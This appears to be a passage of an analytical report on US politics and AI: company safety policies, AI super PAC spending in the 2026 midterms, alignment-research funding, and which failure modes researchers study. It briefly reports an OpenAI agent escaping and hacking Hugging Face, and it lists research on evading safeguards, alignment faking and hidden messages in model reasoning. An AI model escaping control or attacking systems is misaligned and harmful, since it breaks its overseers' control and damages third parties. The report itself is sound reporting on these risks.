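Anthropic changed its safety framework during the dispute. On February 24, the day Hegseth met Amodei, the company published a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it takes as its models become more capable. The new version dropped a promise not to train a model unless Anthropic could show in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Anthropic said that it would achieve little by stopping if its rivals continued, and that the federal government now put competitiveness first.

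The shared date is probably a coincidence, since Hegseth was demanding a say over how the military used Claude, not how Anthropic trained it. But politics had an indirect effect, because Anthropic had hoped that governments would turn promises like its own into rules for everyone, and it said they had not.

OpenAI loosened its safety framework in April 2025 and stopped tracking persuasion as a risk. It can now reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protections. OpenAI and Anthropic both weakened commitments that could have left them behind a competitor, but only Anthropic was in a fight with the government, so competition is a more likely cause than political pressure.

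AI companies changed their published tests for discrimination less than their language about fairness. A common test called BBQ gives a model a short story, such as one about a grandfather and grandson booking a taxi by phone, and asks which of them struggled with the technology. When the story doesn't include the answer, a model that picks the grandfather is relying on a stereotype. Anthropic published BBQ results for Claude 3 in March 2024 and for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI published them for GPT-5 that August, so both companies were still using the test under Trump. However, recent models get nearly every question right, so the test is now easy to pass and its results provide little information about bias.

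There is some evidence of action behind the calls to slow down. After an OpenAI agent escaped and hacked Hugging Face, Altman said the company had stopped training that model. Fortune (2026) reports that both companies took steps to pause training while they investigated incidents. However, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra three days before Pachocki's warning. Two days after the warning, it announced that an even more powerful model had proved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. A company can pause one training run in response to an accident without slowing down overall.

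### The charge of opportunism

Critics on the right still suspect that AI companies' warnings are a way to get favourable rules. In August 2026, Sacks accused Amodei of wanting "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences (Fortune (2026)). Writing for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Swanson (2026) argues in *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment* that the greatest threat is a partnership between government and large AI companies "under the guise of safety". The economic argument has some merit, because large companies already have the lawyers and security teams to get through a complicated certification process, while a startup would have to hire them (Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026)).

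Alex Bores, a Democratic member of New York's state assembly, made a different complaint in September. He said technology companies had a long history of "messaging one thing" while paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. A company can want one national rule and oppose a state's version of it without contradicting itself, but OpenAI would be more convincing if it named an audit law it would accept.

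The companies reply that they cannot slow down safely unless others do too. That difficulty is real, but it also means a company can call for a joint slowdown and give up nothing until its rivals agree. Anthropic's refusal in February is better evidence of sincerity. Anthropic says the government's blacklisting cost it billions of dollars in lost business and damaged its reputation shortly before it planned to sell shares to the public. This evidence is also mixed, because the refusal may have won it customers, and Fortune (2026) had already observed that the remedies Amodei recommends tend to suit Anthropic's brand.

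## Election spending and safety philanthropy

Anthropic and the president of OpenAI funded opposing sides of the 2026 midterm campaign. By late September, AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to political groups, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). The two sides mainly disagreed over whether one federal law should override the states' AI laws. Some alignment researchers also donated, which could affect how politicians see alignment research.

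### The fight over state AI laws

Congress has passed no general law on AI, so states have written their own laws on subjects such as hiring, insurance and the most powerful models. Developers complain that following many different rules is expensive, and many want Congress to preempt the state laws.

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Seventeen Republican governors objected, as did Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to keep her state's protections for musicians and children. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the moratorium. The vote overstates the opposition to preempting state AI laws, because Ted Cruz, who had promoted the moratorium, also voted to remove it after a compromise with Blackburn collapsed.

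In December 2025, Donald Trump tried to act without Congress by signing an executive order on state AI laws. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over these laws, and the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered too burdensome. States with laws on that list could lose some broadband money. The order singled out Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which it said might force AI models to give false answers. Trump had made a similar complaint about DEI in his "woke AI" order.

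An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so Trump also asked his advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress. The midterms would decide who voted on it, and because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, donors on both sides had a reason to support candidates from both parties.

### The four networks

Most of the money went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with a candidate. The table draws on Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, a guide from the Higher Ground Institute.

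| Network | Main donors | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna ($25 million) | Light regulation under one federal law |
| Public First | Anthropic ($40 million) | Binding safety rules with support from both parties |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI industry employees and teachers' unions | Stronger regulation; making AI industry money a liability for candidates |
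| Tomorrow Together | Democratic Party donors | Making Democrats the party that stands up to the AI industry |

Leading the Future and Public First each have one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans. Leading the Future copied its plan from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that helped defeat several critics of the industry in 2024 (Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*). Such a committee can also influence politicians it spends no money on, because they keep quiet after seeing what happened to a colleague.

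The AI industry's campaign advertisements often had little to do with AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one industry-funded ad that praised a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA" and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". The industry seems to have been buying goodwill from likely winners in both parties rather than trying to change minds about AI.

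Public First also wanted allies in both parties, but for a different reason. It thinks safety rules will last only if Democrats and Republicans both feel responsible for them. In July, its nonprofit arm announced a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together are more partisan. One of Tomorrow Together's two leaders, Rob Flaherty, worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, and all six of the group's targets in November were Republicans. Democratic organisers founded Guardrails Alliance, although it also attacked a Democratic congressman, Jimmy Gomez of California. Its executive director, Shaunna Thomas, thinks most Americans disagree with Republican leaders about AI and wants Democrats to take up the issue "boldly" (Curi,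 2026, *AI safety money floods into political races*).

### Which side spent more

By Gage's count, the industry side had spent $27.9 million by November 6, and safety and populist groups had spent $44.4 million. A second count, PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers*, runs to November 11 and shows the industry side spending more.

| Count | Industry side | Groups that want stronger regulation |
|---|---|---|
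| Gage, to November 6 | $27.9 million | $44.4 million |
| PaidForPolitics, to November 11 | $36.0 million | $26.8 million |

The two sources probably count different spending. PaidForPolitics divides the industry's total into $27.9 million supporting candidates and $8.2 million opposing them. Gage's industry figure exactly matches the $27.9 million, so it may leave out the spending against candidates. For the industry's opponents, PaidForPolitics counts only Public First's committees and omits Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together.

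The more complete figures for each side are $36.0 million for the industry and $44.4 million for its opponents. Their total of about $80 million is close to the $79 million reported by another tracker, Tech Influence Watch (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The groups that want regulation therefore probably spent about $8 million more on candidates than the industry did, rather than the $16.5 million more that Gage's figures imply. Committees had to file their post-election reports by December 3, and those could change the totals again.

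These networks spend only part of their money on candidates. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million and finished with just over $20 million. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites The Intercept's finding that the super PAC had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, a practice that a watchdog group says broke disclosure rules.

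Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future. Curi attributes the withdrawal partly to a revolt by OpenAI's staff. In October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### The New York primary

The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June, so it was not a fight between the parties. One candidate, Alex Bores, had co-written New York's RAISE Act, which regulates developers of the most powerful models. Leading the Future spent about $8 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Other groups brought the total spent in his favor to $19 million, according to Fortune (2026).

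Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. The industry defeated a prominent critic, but the winner also supports regulation. Public First and its allies lost despite spending more than twice as much as their opponents. Lasher told the companies he would not take his cues "from either of you".

One primary is weak evidence of how spending affects elections, since voters may have preferred Lasher for other reasons. But it does show that a fight over one candidate can draw attention to an issue. Bores told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

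### What the November results can show

The Democrats that Public First backed won, and most of its Republicans lost. Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races it entered, each time backing a Republican. Gage names 13 candidates funded by one of these two networks, not counting those Leading the Future backed in safe seats.

| Network | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
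| Leading the Future | 1 won | 3 lost |
| Public First | 4 won | 1 won, 4 lost |

Predicting that every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose would have been right in 12 of the 13 cases, compared with eight for predicting that the safety network's candidates would win. In one Florida district the two networks supported opposing candidates, and the Democrat, backed by the industry network, won.

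Democrats won control of Congress and flipped more than 40 House seats, so most Republicans in close races were going to struggle no matter who paid for their advertisements. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* shows the same pattern among committees with no particular interest in AI. In decided races, 3% of the main Republican Senate super PAC's spending went to the winning side, compared with 100% of its Democratic counterpart's.

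All 11 of Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together's targets lost. But both groups attacked Jon Husted, the Republican senator from Ohio, so their two lists name only ten people. Nine were Republicans running in a very bad year for their party. Gomez is the exception, and one result isn't enough to establish what caused the losses.

A better test would compare the Republicans these groups attacked with similar Republicans they left alone. Suppose the attacked Republicans did nine points worse than in the previous election and the others did eight points worse. The attacks would then explain about one point of the decline, and perhaps less, because a committee that wants to claim victories will choose opponents who are already likely to lose.

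Of the five winning Public First candidates Gage names, four are Democrats. The AI safety supporters the network helped elect are therefore mostly from one party, even though it tried to avoid this. Elections can produce this kind of partisan sorting among politicians even if none of them change their minds.

### How much AI mattered to voters

Post-election polls seem to disagree about whether AI affected people's votes. In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor. But the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

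Both can be right, since a voter who chose a candidate mainly because of the cost of living could also consider data centers a major factor, especially if they blamed data centers for their electricity bill. That voter wouldn't mention data centers when asked for the main reason for their vote, but would find it easy to say yes to a question about AI alone. Buchanan's respondents also put AI companies and data centers among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on. AI seems to have become an issue that many people want action on but that decides few votes.

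Democrats ran advertisements against technology companies or data centers in more than 130 federal and governors' races, according to a Semafor analysis cited in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). Only two months earlier, *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified* (Wilkins, 2026) had described both parties as unwilling to take on the industry.

### Which party people trust on AI

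Before the election, neither party was clearly more trusted on AI. Labow reports that in AP-NORC's September 2026 poll, 23% of respondents trusted Democrats more to handle AI and 21% trusted Republicans more, a gap too small to distinguish from a tie. Another 39% trusted neither party, and most of the rest trusted both equally.

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans preferred their own party on AI, and about three in ten in each group trusted neither party on the issue. People who don't trust their party's leaders on a subject have less reason to adopt those leaders' opinions, which should slow partisan sorting, at least for now.

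Trump's ratings were also poor, with 31% approving of how he handled AI and 67% disapproving. Democrats had gained so little from this that voters probably did not yet see them as an alternative. The poll preceded most of the campaign's final advertising, so later answers could differ. A lasting Democratic lead would suggest that voters had come to see AI as the party's issue, although voters can trust one party more even when the two sides agree about the danger.

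In Politico's September poll, Democrats and Republicans had fairly similar instincts about the danger of AI. Politico asked respondents what they would do if they were developing AI and saw signs that it could destroy humanity. Most (62%) said they would stop and hope other labs did the same, with 66% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans giving this answer. Since a majority in each party chose the cautious option, a politician from either one could campaign on it.

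### The dispute over partisan allies

Advocates of AI safety disagree about whether to work with openly partisan groups. Those against it fear that if Democrats become the most prominent supporters of AI safety, Republicans will oppose it as a Democratic cause. The best-known account of how this could happen is Merkley and Stecula's theory that Democratic messages about climate change made Republicans more sceptical of it.

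In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, Garrison Lovely (2026) agrees that a more hostile right would be bad but thinks partisan allies are unlikely to cause it. He argues that a politician who adopts a popular position improves their own image without damaging the position's. Trump backed down on tariffs and on his immigration operation in Minneapolis after intense criticism from Democrats, because both were unpopular. When Bernie Sanders came out against Flock cameras, which read number plates, many people on the right who dislike him said they agreed.

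Lovely's other argument is about salience. Trump may be the only person who could bring about a pause in advanced AI development before 2029, and he will not want to do anything he thinks would hurt the stock market. He might do it if enough people demanded it, and many of the people with large audiences are partisan. Lovely would also fund right-wing groups, and expects few of them to turn down a donor for supporting the left as well.

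Popularity may not protect an issue from partisan sorting. Large majorities once wanted action on global warming, and most Republicans supported requiring the measles vaccine for school, but both issues later split by party. Guber also found that people divide once they know more about an issue and where leaders stand on it, so drawing attention to an issue could speed up the split.

Lovely's examples also concern a different outcome. Tariffs and the Minneapolis operation tested whether a president would give way on policies he could reverse within days, which didn't require anyone to stay persuaded for ten years. The reaction to Sanders is closer to what Lovely needs to show, but people who post in agreement may not be typical of Republicans.

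Recent opinion on AI fits his view better. In September 2026, conservatives were about as concerned that AI will end humanity as they had been in 2023, even though liberals had become much more worried. In November, many Republicans voted against data centers after months of Democratic advertising on the subject. If Democratic messages were driving Republicans away from these concerns, some sign of it should have appeared by now.

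But it may be too early for a backlash. Republican belief in climate change fell only after Democrats had become more worried about it, around the time Barack Obama won the presidency. Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, and a backlash could begin when they start passing AI bills. If Republican opinion hasn't changed after a year of such bills, that would be strong evidence for Lovely's view.

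The checklist from the earlier cases also helps identify what each strategy changes. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together make the best-known advocates more likely to belong to one side, and news coverage more likely to present AI safety as a fight between the parties. Public First's conservative project makes both less likely. An advocate's party doesn't determine the remedy, since a Democrat could propose testing by an existing department and a Republican could propose a new regulator.

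Merck's campaign for the HPV vaccine shows the risk of paying both sides at once. A group that conservatives distrusted and the Republican governor of Texas both accepted the company's money, as Lovely would predict, but Texas legislators overturned the governor's vaccine mandate once the payments became public. A conservative group that accepts money from a donor to Democrats may similarly lose its audience, even if it keeps its funding.

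Lovely's strategy is probably better for getting a quick concession from Trump. The worry about partisan allies matters more for anything that has to survive several elections, such as publicly funded alignment research, which a new administration can cancel. Some Democrats object to Guardrails Alliance for a different reason. They say that attacking members of their party could help elect Republicans who are less interested in regulating AI.

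### Who pays for alignment research

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest charitable funder of alignment research. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Other important funders include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and Schmidt Sciences, the charity of the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy.

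In February 2025, Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million over the next five months for technical research on AI safety. Its request for proposals listed 21 research areas, including ways of getting around a model's safeguards, models that pretend to share their developers' aims during training, hidden messages in a model's written reasoning, and methods for inspecting what happens inside a model. None of the 21 was devoted to discrimination, job loss or misinformation.

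Partisan sorting is unlikely to be the reason Open Philanthropy focuses on loss of control. The charity had been making grants to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe since 2015, when Obama was president and few voters had any opinion about that risk. It chose this focus because its staff and donors have long thought that the stakes are highest there.

Philanthropies were still funding alignment research in 2026. Schmidt Sciences, for example, is one of the backers of Britain's Alignment Project. The project's money comes from several countries, so a change of government in Washington could not end it.

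Politics can still affect what a charity funds. In June 2024, Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give, withdrew from several smaller causes, but not from alignment research. Moskovitz explained in an online discussion that money was not his only constraint, and that controversial grants also used up attention and political influence. His comments show that a major donor has considered the political consequences of grants, but not that party politics has influenced which alignment failures Coefficient Giving pays people to study.

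Its published grants could provide better evidence. If partisan pressure affected its funding, grants on politically awkward topics should have become rarer after January 2025, while similar grants from charities outside the United States continued. Interviews with the staff who choose the grants would also help, because charities do not usually publish the proposals they reject.

Critics can portray the funding as partisan in several ways. Moskovitz has given tens of millions of dollars to Democratic campaigns. Curi reports that Coefficient Giving has close ties to senior people at Anthropic, and that Trump's allies have begun attacking both Anthropic and safety advocates connected to effective altruism, the movement the charity grew out of. American law bars charities from taking part in election campaigns, but their donors and the researchers they support can do so as individuals. Donors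 to pro-regulation campaigns in 2026 included Aryan Bhatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that people can't trust.

These connections could become more important if Anthropic sells shares to the public. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all the company's co-founders had promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Even a small part of that could pay for far more alignment research than Open Philanthropy's $40 million did. Such donations would also make the field more dependent on people at a company that the president has called "radical left", which could put off Republicans who might otherwise support the research.

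## Which failure modes researchers study

AI research papers on discrimination became more common worldwide after Donald Trump returned to office. If partisan sorting had changed what researchers study, these papers should have become rarer, at least in the United States. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly review of the field by Stanford University's HAI institute, counts the papers on four subjects that six leading AI conferences accepted.

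| Subject | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | 285 | 276 | 521 | 641 |
| Fairness and bias | 169 | 212 | 408 | 462 |
| Transparency and explainability | 231 | 393 | 355 | 405 |
| Privacy and data governance | 92 | 213 | 186 | 248 |

The biggest change came in 2024, under Joe Biden, when the numbers of fairness and safety papers both almost doubled. In 2025, there were 72 fairness papers for every 100 safety papers, down from 78 in 2024 but well above 59 in 2022, so fairness research has not clearly declined relative to safety research.

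The 2025 figures come too early to show much effect from that year's cuts. Four of the six conferences (AAAI, ICLR, ICML and FAccT) closed submissions for their 2025 meetings by the end of January, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) began its mass cancellations in April. A scientist who lost a grant that spring could also have kept publishing finished work for another year.

### What counts as safety research

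Stanford HAI finds papers by keyword search and can count one paper under several subjects. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to assign each of the 55,794 papers accepted by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019 to one of four classes, based on its title and abstract. The classes were AI safety, ethics and fairness, truthfulness and reliability, and general capabilities. Safety's share grew from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, excluding that year's NeurIPS. The share rose especially fast between 2023 and 2024, so most of the growth can't be a response to Trump's second term.

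The model also sorted the 2,328 safety papers by subject. The table shows some of the 17 categories.

| Category | What researchers do | Papers, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Work out what happens inside a model | 657 |
| Alignment training | Train models to behave as intended | 457 |
| Adversarial robustness | Keep models reliable when someone tampers with their input | 298 |
| Red-teaming | Attack models to find their failures | 286 |
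| Scheming and deception | Study models that mislead people | 34 |
| Control | Limit the harm an untrustworthy model can do | 9 |

Deception and control together make up less than 2% of the safety papers. Much of that research appears in preprints, company reports and blog posts, so these three conferences are a poor place to look for a shift towards loss of control. The growth in safety papers came mostly from researchers without known ties to the field's specialist organisations or charitable funders. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had such a tie, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026, so political pressure on a few charities would not affect most of these papers.

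The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), part of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, has a much broader definition, which covers bias, explainability, robustness and alignment. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* explains that staff labelled a sample of articles by hand. ETO then wrote rules, many based on keywords, to label a larger set, and used those labels to train a classifier for all English-language AI articles. ETO's total would stay the same if every researcher on bias switched to deception, because the definition covers both.

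ETO's data end in 2024 but provide a useful baseline. According to ETO's *AI safety*, the number of safety articles with American authors grew 66% between 2019 and 2024, while the number with Chinese authors grew 365%. The American share was therefore already shrinking before 2025.

### The fall in American papers

One of Stanford HAI's figures does look like the effect of the cuts. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of US papers across its four subjects fell from 788 to 394, while the number from China rose from 322 to 812.

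The evidence does not support blaming Trump for most of this decline. Researchers had submitted many of the 2025 papers before he took office, and Europe's output also fell in both 2024 and 2025. The count also differs between editions of the source. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) gave the American total for 2024 as 669, while the next edition gave it as 788. Neither edition shows how many of the American papers were about fairness, so the decline could have affected every subject equally.

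### Separating politics from other causes

Researchers change subjects for many reasons, but the reasons should leave different patterns in the data.

| Possible cause | Pattern to look for |
|---|---|
| American party politics | A fall in the United States after a change of party control, mainly among researchers who depend on public money |
| More capable models | More papers on deception in every country, following the release of models that can deceive |
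| A new incident | A burst of papers on one failure, some months after the event |
| Company demand | Growth that starts with papers by company researchers |
| Fashion | Many papers that build on the same influential paper or benchmark |

Comparing countries helps separate these causes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fairness papers fall from 100 to 80 in the United States and from 100 to 95 in Europe. The European fall of 5 reflects causes that affected researchers everywhere, such as research fashion. The extra American fall of 20 − 5 = 15 papers is the estimated effect of American politics.

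That estimate could be wrong in either direction:

- **Relabelled work:** If 10 of the 20 missing American papers still study discrimination but call it "reliability across user groups", a keyword search will overlook them. The true extra fall is then only 5.
- **Publication delay:** If 10 of the 80 remaining American papers were finished before the cuts, and nothing replaces them the next year, the American count will drop to 70. The extra fall will then be 25, provided Europe's count stays at 95.
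- **International co-authorship:** If all five of Europe's missing papers had American co-authors who lost their grants, American politics caused the European fall as well. The effect on American papers is then 20, not 15.

A comparison with another failure mode would help. If the number of American papers on deception also fell by 15 more than the number of European ones, the cuts probably hurt American AI research as a whole, not just fairness research.

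### Research that changed its name

Relabelling is a serious problem in practice. In March 2025, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) told its staff to have "DEI language" removed from grants that did not support DEI activities. Xie, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Still funded, no longer counted*, searched the summaries of continuing projects from before and after this instruction for 235 terms that NIH later used to screen applications. Of the 5,461 summaries that contained at least one of the terms in 2024, 40% contained none a year later. In the previous year, only 4 of 5,242 summaries had lost all their terms.

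NIH uses software that reads these summaries, among other grant text, to calculate how much it spends on minority health. Among projects already in that category, 99.4% of those with unchanged summaries stayed in it, compared with 15.7% of those whose summaries no longer named a racial or ethnic group. The projects that dropped out kept their funding, but NIH no longer counted it as minority health spending.

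Some of the research may have changed as well. Reviewers compared the old and new summaries of 70 projects that no longer named a group, and found that the aims concerning that group had been recast in 49 of them. The summaries can't show whether the scientists then did anything differently.

Climate researchers have also relabelled some of their work. Government Executive (2026) reports that the number of NSF grants mentioning "climate change" fell from 889 in 2023 to 148 in 2025, while mentions of "extreme weather" rose. NSF also approved fewer climate grants, so relabelling explains only part of the drop.

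### Economists and the flagged words

The best evidence that American scientists changed their topics comes from economics. In *Science under Threat?*, Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026) studied 28,081 working papers released between January 2020 and June 2026. Economists post working papers before journals review them, so publication delay is less of a problem.

In early 2025, the press published lists of words that federal agencies were reportedly flagging. Rohner and colleagues used a list of 197 words, including "women", "climate crisis" and "bias". They expected economists to react more strongly at universities that get a large share of their research money from the federal government, so they compared those universities with less dependent ones. A language model checked the context of each word, so that "equity" in a paper about the stock market did not count.

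After the list appeared, papers from the more dependent universities became 2.5 percentage points less likely to use a flagged word about gender, race or the environment, relative to papers from the other universities. This is a large drop, since only about 11% of all the papers used such a word. About half of the drop came from papers mainly about one of those subjects, which suggests that some economists changed what they studied as well as how they described it.

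The drop was about as large among papers that acknowledged no federal funding. Lost grants therefore can't be the whole explanation, and Rohner and colleagues think self-censorship is more likely. However, the main result is on the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.052), and the effect was smaller and not significant when they classified each economist by their own university instead of by the whole team's.

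AI researchers might react differently from economists. Computer scientists may have more to lose, since NSF spent about $1 billion on computing research in 2024, while only 6.5% of the American economics papers acknowledged NSF money. But computer scientists can also get money from companies more easily than most economists can. The same method would work on AI papers, with fairness as the sensitive subject and robustness as the comparison.

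### What scientists say they changed

Several groups have surveyed American scientists. The largest survey is *The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers* by Ithaka S+R, a nonprofit that studies higher education. SciOPS, which polls academic scientists, asked about changes since January 2025. Ground News' *We Asked US Researchers How the Trump Administration's Science Policies Have Affected* gives the sample size of the SciOPS survey, and Techdirt's *US Researchers Say Trump’s Attack On Science Has Resulted In Self-Censorship* gives more of the results. Times Higher Education describes a poll of political scientists by Bright Line Watch, a research group that monitors American democracy.

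| Survey | Who answered | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Ithaka S+R, autumn 2025 | 4,003 researchers in many fields | 20% had avoided topics because of state laws or policies; 8% had lost a federal grant |
| SciOPS | 280 scientists at 131 universities | 55% had edited keywords; almost half had reframed topics; more than a third had abandoned plans for a topic |
| Bright Line Watch | 760 political scientists | A fifth were not studying certain topics |

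The results differ partly because the surveys asked different questions. Ithaka S+R asked about avoiding topics because of state laws, such as those restricting how universities teach about race and gender, while SciOPS asked about any concern over the consequences for a scientist's work or career. Editing keywords is also a much smaller step than abandoning a project, and more scientists said they had edited keywords.

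Ithaka S+R's survey had a response rate of only 3%, and people who have suffered from a policy are probably more willing to answer questions about it. If researchers who had avoided a topic were twice as likely to reply as those who hadn't, the true share who had avoided one would be about 11%, not 20%.

Ithaka S+R's survey is the only one of these with separate results for computer scientists. They were about as likely as social scientists to have avoided a topic, and 38% said federal changes had reduced the research funding available to them, close to the 40% average. Ithaka S+R didn't ask which topics they had avoided, so a computer scientist who dropped a project on facial recognition would have given the same answer as one who dropped a project on climate models.

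In software engineering, NSF rescinded two grants for GenderMag, a method for finding software features that work less well for some people because of their gender. *Political and Ideological Pressure in Software Engineering Research* (2026) reports that after NSF's priorities changed, some researchers switched direction to keep supporting their students and publishing.

Fewer scientists seem to be moving abroad than the headlines suggested. *Existential dread* (2026), a study of physicists, cites a *Nature* poll from March 2025 in which 75% of the US scientists who answered were considering leaving the country. In Ithaka S+R's autumn 2025 survey, 4% had looked for a job in another country because of restrictions on their research. Considering a move takes no effort, and scientists who wanted to leave had more reason to answer *Nature*'s poll.

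### New federal money

Cancelled grants and new calls for proposals both show how a government's research priorities have changed. Before 2025, federal calls covered both technical safety and social effects. In 2023, NSF and Open Philanthropy launched a $20 million programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. The next year, NSF and several other foundations launched a programme on the responsible design of technology, including its ethical and social consequences.

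Trump's AI Action Plan recommended some alignment research but none on discrimination, so technical safety kept the official support that fairness lost. But the plan only made recommendations, and agencies decide what to fund through hundreds of separate calls for proposals. A good comparison would list every federal AI call since 2023 and the failure modes each one named, but no such list seems to exist.

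Screening can change what gets funded even if the calls for proposals stay the same. In December 2025, NIH introduced software that checks applications for certain terms. A lawsuit filed in September 2026 alleges that NIH built it from words that appeared often in the grants it had terminated. If so, officials' choices in 2025 could keep affecting new research after they leave. An applicant who studies whether a medical AI system works equally well for Black patients would find it hard to avoid every flagged term.

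Researchers also have less money to compete for. Ithaka S+R notes that in 2025, NIH and NSF awarded roughly 25% fewer new grants than they had over the previous ten years. A drop that large would reduce the number of fairness papers even if officials treated every subject alike.

### Trust in scientists

Public support for this spending depends partly on whether people trust the scientists who receive it. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of 2,519 adults from October 2025. Trust in scientists to keep the public's interests in mind differed by party, but the report does not give the size of the difference.

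Among Democrats, 54% supported federal funding for AI research, compared with 45% of Republicans, a gap of about 10 points. The gap was only 4 points for funding by industry (57% to 53%).

Attitudes to science mattered more than party for support for federal funding of AI research. Eom and colleagues grouped people by how much they trusted science, deferred to scientists on public decisions and expected science to benefit society. In the highest-scoring group, 62% supported the funding, compared with 32% in the lowest. If trust in scientists keeps dividing along party lines, support for publicly funded AI research could too, even if Democrats and Republicans still agree about the risks of AI.

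### What separate fields lose

Fairness and safety researchers already mostly worked separately before 2025. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They labelled the papers by keyword and used a language model to remove irrelevant ones. Of the 6,442, 2,874 used only safety terms, 2,959 used only ethics terms and 609 used both. About 83% of collaborations stayed within one field, and 5% of papers supplied more than 85% of the connections between the two.

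The two fields are only partly separate. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had used terms from both. But the separation makes AI research easier to sort by party, because a government can cut off support for one group of researchers without many people in the other losing a colleague or a grant.

The disagreement is partly about what makes a useful research problem. Besides the complaint that extinction distracts from present harms, Roytburg and Miller describe one from the safety side, that calls for justice or inclusion are often too vague for an engineer to build into a system. Even so, the two fields need some of the same tools. Fairness researchers want transparency so that people can understand decisions that affect them, and safety researchers want interpretability to find out what a model is really doing.

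Zou, Phan and colleagues showed in *Representation Engineering* (2023) that one technique can serve both. They gave a language model pairs of contrasting prompts, such as instructions to act honestly and to act dishonestly, and recorded the model's internal activity. They used the differences to calculate a direction, a pattern of numbers that tracked honesty. They could then measure how strongly the pattern appeared while the model answered a question, or add it to the model's internal activity to make the answers more honest.

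They used the same procedure on social bias, with examples of racial stereotypes. The direction they found also affected how the model treated gender and occupation, so the model seemed to represent several kinds of bias in a similar way. The models were small by today's standards, and a direction that separates two sets of prompts may track something other than what the researcher intended. But the same method can be used to study both discrimination and deception.

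Losing fairness research could make deception harder to detect. Paired prompts can show clearly that a model discriminates, but proving that a model meant to deceive someone is much harder. Tests for discrimination are therefore a good way to check whether a new interpretability method works before relying on it to catch a lying model.

### The missing data

The available counts cannot show whether American politics has changed which failure modes researchers study. Repeating the worked example with real numbers would require the number of fairness papers for each country and year. Stanford HAI publishes its figures by subject and by country, but not by both together. Neither Stanford HAI nor the conference study has a separate category for misinformation or political slant, the two subjects on which the administration has been most explicit.

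The most useful papers are the newest. Most work that began after the April 2025 cuts will have reached conferences in 2026 or later. Outsiders can't count the studies of deception and loss of control that companies keep private.

Stanford HAI could fill one of these gaps by publishing a breakdown of papers by subject and country, since it has already recorded both for each paper.
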